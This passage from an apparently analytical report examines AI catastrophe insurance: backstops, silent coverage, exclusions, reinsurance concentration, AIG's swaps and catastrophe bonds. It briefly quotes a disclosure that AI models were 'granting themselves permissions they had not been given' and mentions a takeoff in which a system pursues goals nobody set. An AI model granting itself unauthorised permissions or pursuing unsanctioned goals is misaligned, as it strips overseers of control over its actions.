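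Suppose a developer has $100 billion and a 1% chance each year of causing $300 billion of harm. For $0.4 billion a year, it can halve that chance. In a bailout or under a backstop, the government pays everything above the first $20 billion:

| Arrangement | Developer's loss in a disaster | Annual saving from the precaution | Worth $0.4 billion? | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backstop, and no hope of a bailout | $100 billion | $0.5 billion | Yes | $100 billion |
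| No backstop, but an even chance of a bailout | $60 billion on average | $0.3 billion | No | $100 billion or $300 billion |
| Free backstop | $20 billion | $0.1 billion | No | $300 billion |
| Backstop with a flat fee | $20 billion | $0.1 billion | No | $300 billion |
| Backstop with a fee based on risk | $20 billion | $1.5 billion | Yes | $300 billion |

The risk-based fee does best because it starts at the government's full expected cost of $2.8 billion a year and falls by half if the developer takes the precaution. A flat fee of $2.8 billion would raise as much at first but wouldn't make the developer more careful. Either fee helps taxpayers, but charging for a backstop reduces charity hazard only if officials can tell which developers are safer.

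Having no backstop also looks fairly good in the first row, at least for safety. But a government would have to convince developers in advance that it would refuse to help, even if millions of victims went uncompensated. Trout and colleagues think no government can do this credibly. If they are right, the realistic alternative to a backstop paid for in advance is an unfunded bailout.

### The CSIS proposal and its critics

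CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a backstop for AI catastrophes but wait for better data before authorising it. It prefers the Price-Anderson model to the terrorism insurance programme because the industry would pay a large share of the losses first. Using rough figures from Trout and colleagues, it describes about $500 million of private cover, then an industry fund in the low tens of billions, and federal money above that. Congress would have to provide for the federal money explicitly, since the Price-Anderson Act doesn't guarantee it for large reactors.

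The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe. CSIS recommends specifying the kind of model failure, the total losses that would count, and the official who would certify the event, as the Treasury secretary does for terrorism. It cites Merck's long dispute with its insurers over whether a clause excluding acts of war applied to the NotPetya attack. The two sides settled in January 2024, a day before the New Jersey Supreme Court was due to hear the case. A precise definition would help avoid such disputes, but it could miss unexpected disasters, just as a bond's trigger can.

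The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that AI insurance needs this much help. According to CSIS, they argue that insurers are already paying some AI claims under existing policies, and that a specialised market will grow as it did for cyber insurance. They may well be right about ordinary claims, but payouts for a chatbot's mistakes are very weak evidence that private insurers could cover a $300 billion disaster.

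CSIS replies that if these optimists are right, the backstop will never pay out and will cost nothing. But the backstop can make an accident more likely long before anyone claims on it. In the earlier example, the free backstop makes the developer give up a worthwhile precaution even in years without a disaster.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) objects that state-backed compensation could leave profits in private hands while the public bears the losses. It also warns of a race to the bottom, in which countries compete to regulate AI less. It notes that few scholars favour schemes underwritten entirely by the state, except where governments are closely involved in the risky activity or benefit directly from it. A risk-based fee would answer part of the first objection, because developers would pay for the public's exposure while they were still profitable.

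A national backstop might also leave out victims abroad, who could be numerous if a widely used model failed. The international nuclear agreement is not an encouraging precedent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says the agreement would add up to about $57 million in cover for an accident in the United States, less than half of what the owner of a single reactor might owe under the second layer.

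Waiting for data makes sense if AI accidents grow in number and size over several years. It makes much less sense for a sudden takeoff, which could be over before Congress had any relevant data. After the 2001 attacks, Congress took more than a year to pass the terrorism insurance law, even though banks, courts and tax offices were working normally. Congress could instead authorise the backstop now, with a fee based on disputed expert estimates, and revise both as evidence came in. The fee would be wrong at first, but a bailout without agreed terms would in effect charge no fee at all.

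## How insurance can reveal or hide catastrophic risk

People often take an insurance contract as a sign that somebody has measured a danger and can pay for the damage. They can be right, but a contract can also leave a large expected loss out of everyone's accounts, as an unplanned government bailout does.

An insurance contract reduces risk if it lowers the total expected loss across everyone who might bear it. It moves risk if the total stays the same but someone else knowingly bears the loss. It hides risk if the total stays the same or rises while the people who rely on the contract believe the total has fallen.

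One way to find hidden risk is to ask each party what it expects to lose and compare the sum with the true figure. Suppose 1,000 firms start using AI agents, and each agent has a 1% chance per year of causing a $10 million loss. The true expected loss is $100 million a year. (The numbers in this section's worked examples are invented, except where a source supplies them.)

| Contract | Firms expect to lose | Insurers expect to lose | Hidden |
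|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $100 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Policy that names and prices AI | Nothing | $100 million | Nothing |
| Old policy that doesn't mention AI | Nothing | Nothing | $100 million |
| Policy that excludes AI, and firms know | $100 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Policy that excludes AI, and firms haven't noticed | Nothing | Nothing | $100 million |

None of these contracts makes an accident less likely. An insurer could reduce the $100 million by requiring better safeguards, but an exclusion can only change who bears it and who knows about it.

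### Silent coverage

The old policy in the table provides silent coverage, meaning it neither names nor excludes AI. Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, they faced claims under policies written for other dangers, and the Lloyd's market required property reinsurance contracts to explicitly include or exclude cyber losses by 2020.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) argues that silent coverage is harder to sort out for AI than for cyber. With cyber, the usual question is whether a cyberattack caused some other kind of loss. AI might be the cause of the loss, the tool somebody used, the product that failed, or just part of the background. If a chatbot invents a legal precedent and a lawyer cites it in court, the client's claim might fall under professional liability, technology or AI cover, and each insurer has a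 reason to say another should pay.

It's also unclear who would pay. CSIS says there is general agreement that today's broad business policies cover AI. The National Law Review says coverage is less certain, because insurers may argue that harm from an AI system wasn't an accident, or that relying on its output wasn't a professional service. If courts made insurers pay half the claims in the example, insurers and firms would each have to pay $50 million a year that they hadn't planned for.

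Silent coverage also makes accumulation risk harder to see. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) describes insurers' exposure as unmodelled and concentrated around a few AI providers. Suppose an insurer sells 500 customers three policies each, covering cyber losses, professional mistakes and claims against directors, and each policy has a $5 million limit. If the insurer assumes that a faulty AI model could affect only the cyber policies, it will estimate its worst loss at $2.5 billion, although the loss could reach $7.5 billion if all three policies pay in full for every customer.

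### Small policies and large dangers

A policy that explicitly covers AI can also hide risk if people think the insurer has approved a much larger danger than the policy covers. According to the Hindustan Times, insurers are selling specialty policies to the biggest AI companies as a way to reassure regulators and investors. Even a policy for far less than the potential loss shows that an outsider has assessed the risk and will cover some of it.

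An insurer's risk assessment may contain little information about the worst outcomes. Suppose an insurer sells a developer a $50 million policy for $4 million a year. It estimates a 2% annual chance of a claim for the full $50 million, so it expects to pay $1 million a year. One in ten of those claims would come from a disaster that does $100 billion of harm. The expected harm from such disasters is $200 million a year, but the insurer's share is only $100,000. If the disaster were twice as likely, the policy would still be profitable, so the insurer has little reason to pay for a study of how likely it is.

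The tests behind the policy may also be inadequate. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* reports that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re considers benchmark evaluations insufficient for insurers' needs. A regulator should therefore ask what the insurer tested, and compare the policy's limit with the harm the developer could cause.

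### Shared reinsurers and short careers

Insurers can each look safe while relying on the same source of money. Suppose ten insurers would each owe $1 billion after an AI disaster, and each has passed 90% of that risk to the same reinsurer. Each reports that it could lose $100 million. But the reinsurer would owe $9 billion. If it had only $4 billion, it could pay each insurer $400 million, leaving each with a loss of $600 million. An insurer with $800 million in reserve could survive that loss, unless it had invested the reserve in technology shares that lost 40% of their value in the same disaster, leaving it with only $480 million.

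Each insurer in this example could describe its own contract accurately, but the shortfall appears only when somebody adds up the reinsurer's promises to all ten. A supervisor therefore needs to collect information about these promises across the whole market.

Underpricing can hide risk for years because the people who set the price may leave before the loss comes. Suppose a manager sells $1 billion of cover against a disaster with a 2% annual chance. The expected loss is $20 million a year, but the manager charges $15 million a year to win the business and earns a bonus of 5% of the premium. There is an 82% chance that no disaster happens in ten years. In that case, the manager would collect $7.5 million in bonuses over the decade, and later managers and shareholders would take over the underpriced policy. A competitor that charged the full $20 million might have lost its customers in the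 meantime.

### Credit default swaps and AIG

Both problems contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that policymakers and regulators thought financial risk was spread widely when it was concentrated. It also found that pay often rewarded short-term gains and encouraged large bets with limited downside for the person making them.

The clearest case is the insurance group AIG, which had sold credit default swaps. In these contracts, one side pays a regular fee and the other promises to pay if a borrower defaults. They work much like insurance, but the law didn't treat them as such. AIG's swaps covered more than $500 billion of assets, including $78 billion of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities backed by pools of debt such as mortgages.

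The Commission argued that insurance regulation would have forced AIG to keep adequate capital and stopped it from selling protection to speculators or signing contracts that required it to hand over collateral (Insurance Journal, 2011). According to the GAO, the US government's audit office, AIG had to provide more collateral as the CDOs lost value or as its own condition worsened. AIG could therefore run out of money before it owed any claims for defaults.

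Suppose a company with $10 billion in cash has sold protection on $80 billion of bonds and must hand over cash equal to any fall in their price. It can cover a 10% fall, which requires $8 billion, but not a 15% fall, which requires $12 billion, even if every borrower is still paying on time.

By the definition above, these swaps hid risk. The buyers thought they were protected, while AIG's senior managers, according to the Commission, didn't know the terms and risks of the company's exposure. The government eventually committed public money to rescue AIG. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent money to buy CDOs from the swaps' buyers, who agreed to end the contracts.

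Besides the swaps, AIG had a problem with mortgage investments it had made with money from lending out its insurance subsidiaries' securities. People also disagree about whether swaps did much to cause the wider crisis. Peter Wallison, a member of the Commission, blamed government policies that promoted home ownership and said the inquiry had found no evidence that credit default swaps played a significant role, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2011). But even if he is right about the wider crisis, AIG had made promises it couldn't keep without public money.

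### Bonds that fail only in the worst years

A contract can also hide risk when everyone knows the chance of a loss but ignores the economic conditions in which it would happen. In *Economic Catastrophe Bonds*, Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008) studied this problem in bonds that default only when the economy is in very bad shape, rather than after a hurricane or earthquake.

Suppose two bonds each have a 1% chance per year of losing $100. One defaults because of bad luck in an ordinary year. The other defaults only in a slump that halves investors' living standards, which makes an extra dollar worth four times as much under the earlier assumption. Investors should want about $1 a year to bear the first risk and $4 to bear the second. A credit rating that measures only the chance of default would be the same for both.

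Coval and colleagues prove that, among bonds with a given chance of default, the cheapest to supply is one that defaults only in the worst economic conditions. An issuer can therefore profit by selling such bonds to buyers who look only at ratings.

Banks could make something close to this bond by pooling many loans and dividing the income into slices, or tranches. The junior slices take the first losses, and the senior slice loses money only after the junior slices are wiped out. In a large pool, individual borrowers' bad luck mostly averages out, so the senior slice is safe unless a slump hits many borrowers together. Pooling makes the senior slice's losses rarer but concentrates them in the years when investors can least afford them.

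Coval and colleagues tested this on slices of an index of credit default swaps on large American companies. They estimated that buyers of a top-rated slice could have earned four to five times as much extra return by taking similar risks with stock-market options. They attributed the gap to investors relying too heavily on ratings.

Seo and Wachter (2016), in *Do Rare Events Explain CDX Tranche Spreads?*, presented a model that can explain both the low returns on senior slices before the crisis and the high ones during it without assuming that investors were naive. In the model, investors thought the chance of an economic disaster was close to zero before the crisis and about 4% a year in September 2008. Seo and Wachter also describe an earlier objection by Collin-Dufresne, Goldstein and Yang that Coval and colleagues had in effect assumed that all defaults happened at the end of five years.

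It is therefore unclear whether ratings misled investors in this market. Most companies in the index also survived, so protection on its senior slices never paid out, unlike the mortgage-related contracts that hurt AIG. But a rating that doesn't account for when losses occur is still a poor guide to what a bond should pay. An agency might give an AI catastrophe bond and a hurricane bond the same rating because each had a 2% chance of loss, even though the AI disaster would be more likely to damage the investors' other holdings too.

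### What prices, refusals and exclusions reveal

Insurance can also bring risks to light, because an insurer that may have to pay has a reason to look for them. Each of its decisions could have other explanations, though:

| Signal | What it may reveal | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A quoted price | Somebody will risk money on these terms | The cost of capital, or a wish to win business |
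| A refusal to quote | The insurer fears a loss it can't limit | It lacks data, capital or expertise |
| A written exclusion | The insurer has noticed the exposure | Legal uncertainty, a standard form, or a plan to sell separate cover |
| A disclosure to investors | The company knows of a danger | Protection against later lawsuits |

The price of catastrophe insurance is a poor measure of the chance of a catastrophe when most of it pays for capital. The price can also change very quickly. Seo and Wachter report that the cost of insuring against economic catastrophe rose more than a hundredfold between 2005 and September 2008. The low price in 2005 at best reflected what investors believed.

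The conditions an insurer sets may be more useful than the price it charges. CSIS reports that the insurer Beazley now asks customers structured questions about how they manage AI, and that Munich Re tested an AI tool for screening mortgages before insuring its performance. Others could learn from those questions and tests even without seeing the premium.

An insurer's refusal reveals more about a customer's risk when the insurer rarely refuses safe customers. Suppose 20% of AI systems are dangerous and an insurer refuses 90% of those. If it also refuses 60% of safe systems because it doesn't understand them, a system it refuses has only a 27% chance of being dangerous. If it refuses just 10% of safe systems, the chance is 69%. A specialist insurer that covers a developer's competitors but refuses the developer therefore gives a much stronger warning than an insurer that avoids AI altogether.

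An insurer's refusal to cover a risk can change behaviour even when it reveals nothing new about the risk. When insurers withdrew war-risk cover for the Strait of Hormuz on 5 March 2026, shipowners already knew about the war, but according to CSIS, the lack of cover made the economic risk of using the strait too high for them.

Exclusions are weaker signals when they cost insurers almost nothing to adopt. AIG told the *Wall Street Journal*, in the report reprinted by the *Hindustan Times*, that it automatically adopts the industry's standard forms, which gives it the option of excluding AI later. An exclusion can be more informative if the insurer explains it. Leung and colleagues found that exclusions for architects and engineers cited research on how often legal and general-purpose AI tools invent answers. These citations show what worried the insurers, but the research had little to do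 with designing buildings, so the insurers may have lacked good data on their own customers.

Anthropic may have included its general warning about insurers' capacity mostly for legal protection, but its specific disclosures are harder to dismiss. Bloomberg Law quotes the company as admitting that models had been "granting themselves permissions they had not been given." Investors reportedly still ordered six times as many shares as were available, perhaps because they already knew about the danger or thought the likely profits outweighed it.

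Insurance can also discourage people inside a company from recording what they know. The venture capitalist David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers could sometimes deny cover to a company's directors because of a safety problem reported internally. He sees this as a way to help enforce a voluntary industry agreement. The threat of losing cover would give executives a reason to fix problems, but also a reason not to write them down. A better rule would deny cover to directors who ignored or concealed a problem and protect those who reported it promptly.

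### The AI market of 2026

The AI insurance market is a test of whether insurers can bring silent coverage into the open before a large loss. The insurance data company Verisk introduced three standard exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The National Law Review gives their scope:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation.
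- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that covers products and completed work.

All three Verisk forms apply to general liability policies, which many businesses use for everyday claims, and insurers can choose whether to adopt them. Some insurers exclude more. W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion applies to almost any use of AI and is written for several kinds of policy, including those for directors and professionals. Leung and colleagues counted 39 kinds of AI threat that it excludes, compared with three for the Verisk forms, although they read the Verisk wording narrowly.

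Bloomberg Law reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. An insurer has to file separately in each state, so there are far fewer insurers than filings. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and 60 insurers filing once in each of 40 states would produce 2,400 filings. Regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests by April. But Bloomberg Law describes the rollout of AI exclusions so far as limited, so much of the silent coverage probably remains.

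When insurers do use the exclusions, business owners may wrongly think they have renewed last year's cover, according to another article in the National Law Review. An exclusion for harm "arising out of" AI can also apply when AI was only one of several causes. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has called exclusions a "backward step" that will lead to more disputes, and says it will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes them. As the clients' broker, Marsh has an interest in keeping their cover broad.

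The most widely quoted figure on silent coverage, from AIUC's report by Trout and colleagues, is that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents sits in conventional policies. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), some industry figures call AIUC's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products, which AIUC does sell.

The Hindustan Times attributes a similar figure, more than 90%, to the broker Aon. This may not be independent support, because Aon's Kevin Kalinich co-wrote the AIUC report, as Rosanes notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The broker WTW provides somewhat better support for the general claim. *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) reports that WTW's researchers found AI exposure building up in several kinds of policy, often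 without any wording on AI. But WTW also earns money from arranging insurance, and its finding doesn't establish the 90% figure.

Leung and colleagues' results may be compatible with AIUC's figure, although they appear to contradict it. They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found a public position in 461 of the possible combinations. Of these, 53% offered cover, 20% excluded it and 28% were silent. Leung and colleagues counted a small specialist policy the same as a standard one that millions of businesses might hold, while AIUC's figure is supposed to measure exposure. Most of the products could therefore mention AI even if most of the exposure were under policies that are silent on it.

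Even if accurate, a silent share of 90% wouldn't show how large the exposure is, and a lower share wouldn't necessarily mean less risk. Suppose insurers have $9 billion of silent exposure and $1 billion under policies that name AI. If exclusions removed $6 billion of the silent exposure, the silent share would fall to 75%, but policyholders would bear that $6 billion and accidents would be no less likely.

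Some of the first policies and policy additions that name AI are:

| Seller | Introduced | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | 2018 | Models that perform worse than promised |
| Armilla | April 2025 | Invented answers and other AI errors |
| AIUC | July 2025 | Failures of AI agents |
| Coalition | December 2025 | Responding to deepfakes |
| HSB | March 2026 | AI liability of small businesses |

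These policies reveal some risk, but their marketing can suggest more cover than their wording provides. Leung and colleagues relied mostly on public descriptions and warn that a stricter standard of evidence would support far fewer claims of cover. They also note that a deepfake policy may pay for responding to a fake video but leave stolen money to a separate crime policy. Such a deepfake policy might pay for little of a loss like the $25 million that fraudsters took from Arup.

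A policy's definition of AI could create a larger gap. Bloomberg Law describes one policy form that defines AI as a system that uses "human-defined objectives". An insurer might argue that the policy therefore doesn't cover a system pursuing goals nobody gave it, which is one of people's main worries about a takeoff. Cover might still apply if the system's developers had set its original objective, but a buyer should settle this before relying on the policy.

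Insurers have done the least about correlated losses. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers the build-up of claims across many insurers when one AI provider fails. Insurers are starting to name and price ordinary mistakes by AI, but their policies still either exclude the losses most likely to overwhelm insurers or don't mention them.

### Testing a policy, a bond and a backstop

Four questions help to tell whether a contract reduces, moves or hides risk:

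1. Does anyone have to become safer to get or keep it?
2. Who bears losses above the limit or outside the wording, and do they know?
3. Has the payer set money aside, and could the same disaster destroy that money?
4. Will the people who set the price still be responsible when the loss comes?

AIUC's policy for AI agents covers up to $50 million and requires an audit. The audit could reduce risk if customers fix the problems it finds, but the policy is too new for claims to show whether they do. For a business whose worst loss is $40 million, the policy mainly transfers risk to the insurer, provided that the wording covers that loss and one faulty model doesn't cause too many other claims at once. If a developer that could cause $100 billion of harm bought the same policy, the policy would cover only 0.05% of that harm. If regulators then treated the audit as approval of the developer's whole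 business, the policy would hide the remaining risk.

The $300 million catastrophe bond in the previous section mainly moves risk to investors, who know they could lose their money and have already handed it over. *Catastrophe Bonds, Reinsurance, and the Optimal Collateralization of Risk-Transfer* (Lakdawalla and Zanjani, 2012) shows that putting up the money in advance can help the buyers who would suffer most if an insurer defaulted. In the example of ten insurers with one reinsurer, an insurer covered by a $900 million bond instead of by the reinsurer would collect the whole amount, while each of the other nine would get about $444 million from the reinsurer.

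The bond reduces risk only if the developer's payments fall when the developer becomes safer. It could still hide risk if victims expected the bond to pay for a disaster that didn't meet its trigger, or if investors relied on a rating that left out their other losses at the same time.

The Price-Anderson system, a backstop for nuclear accidents, both moves and hides risk. Up to the liability limit, reactor owners share the cost of a large accident, and each knows roughly what it might owe. Above the limit, victims depend on a later decision by Congress. If specialists such as Trout and colleagues can read the system as a firm government promise, people who live near a reactor probably can too. A law that specified in advance who would pay for harm above the limit would make that risk visible, even if it didn't make the reactor safer.
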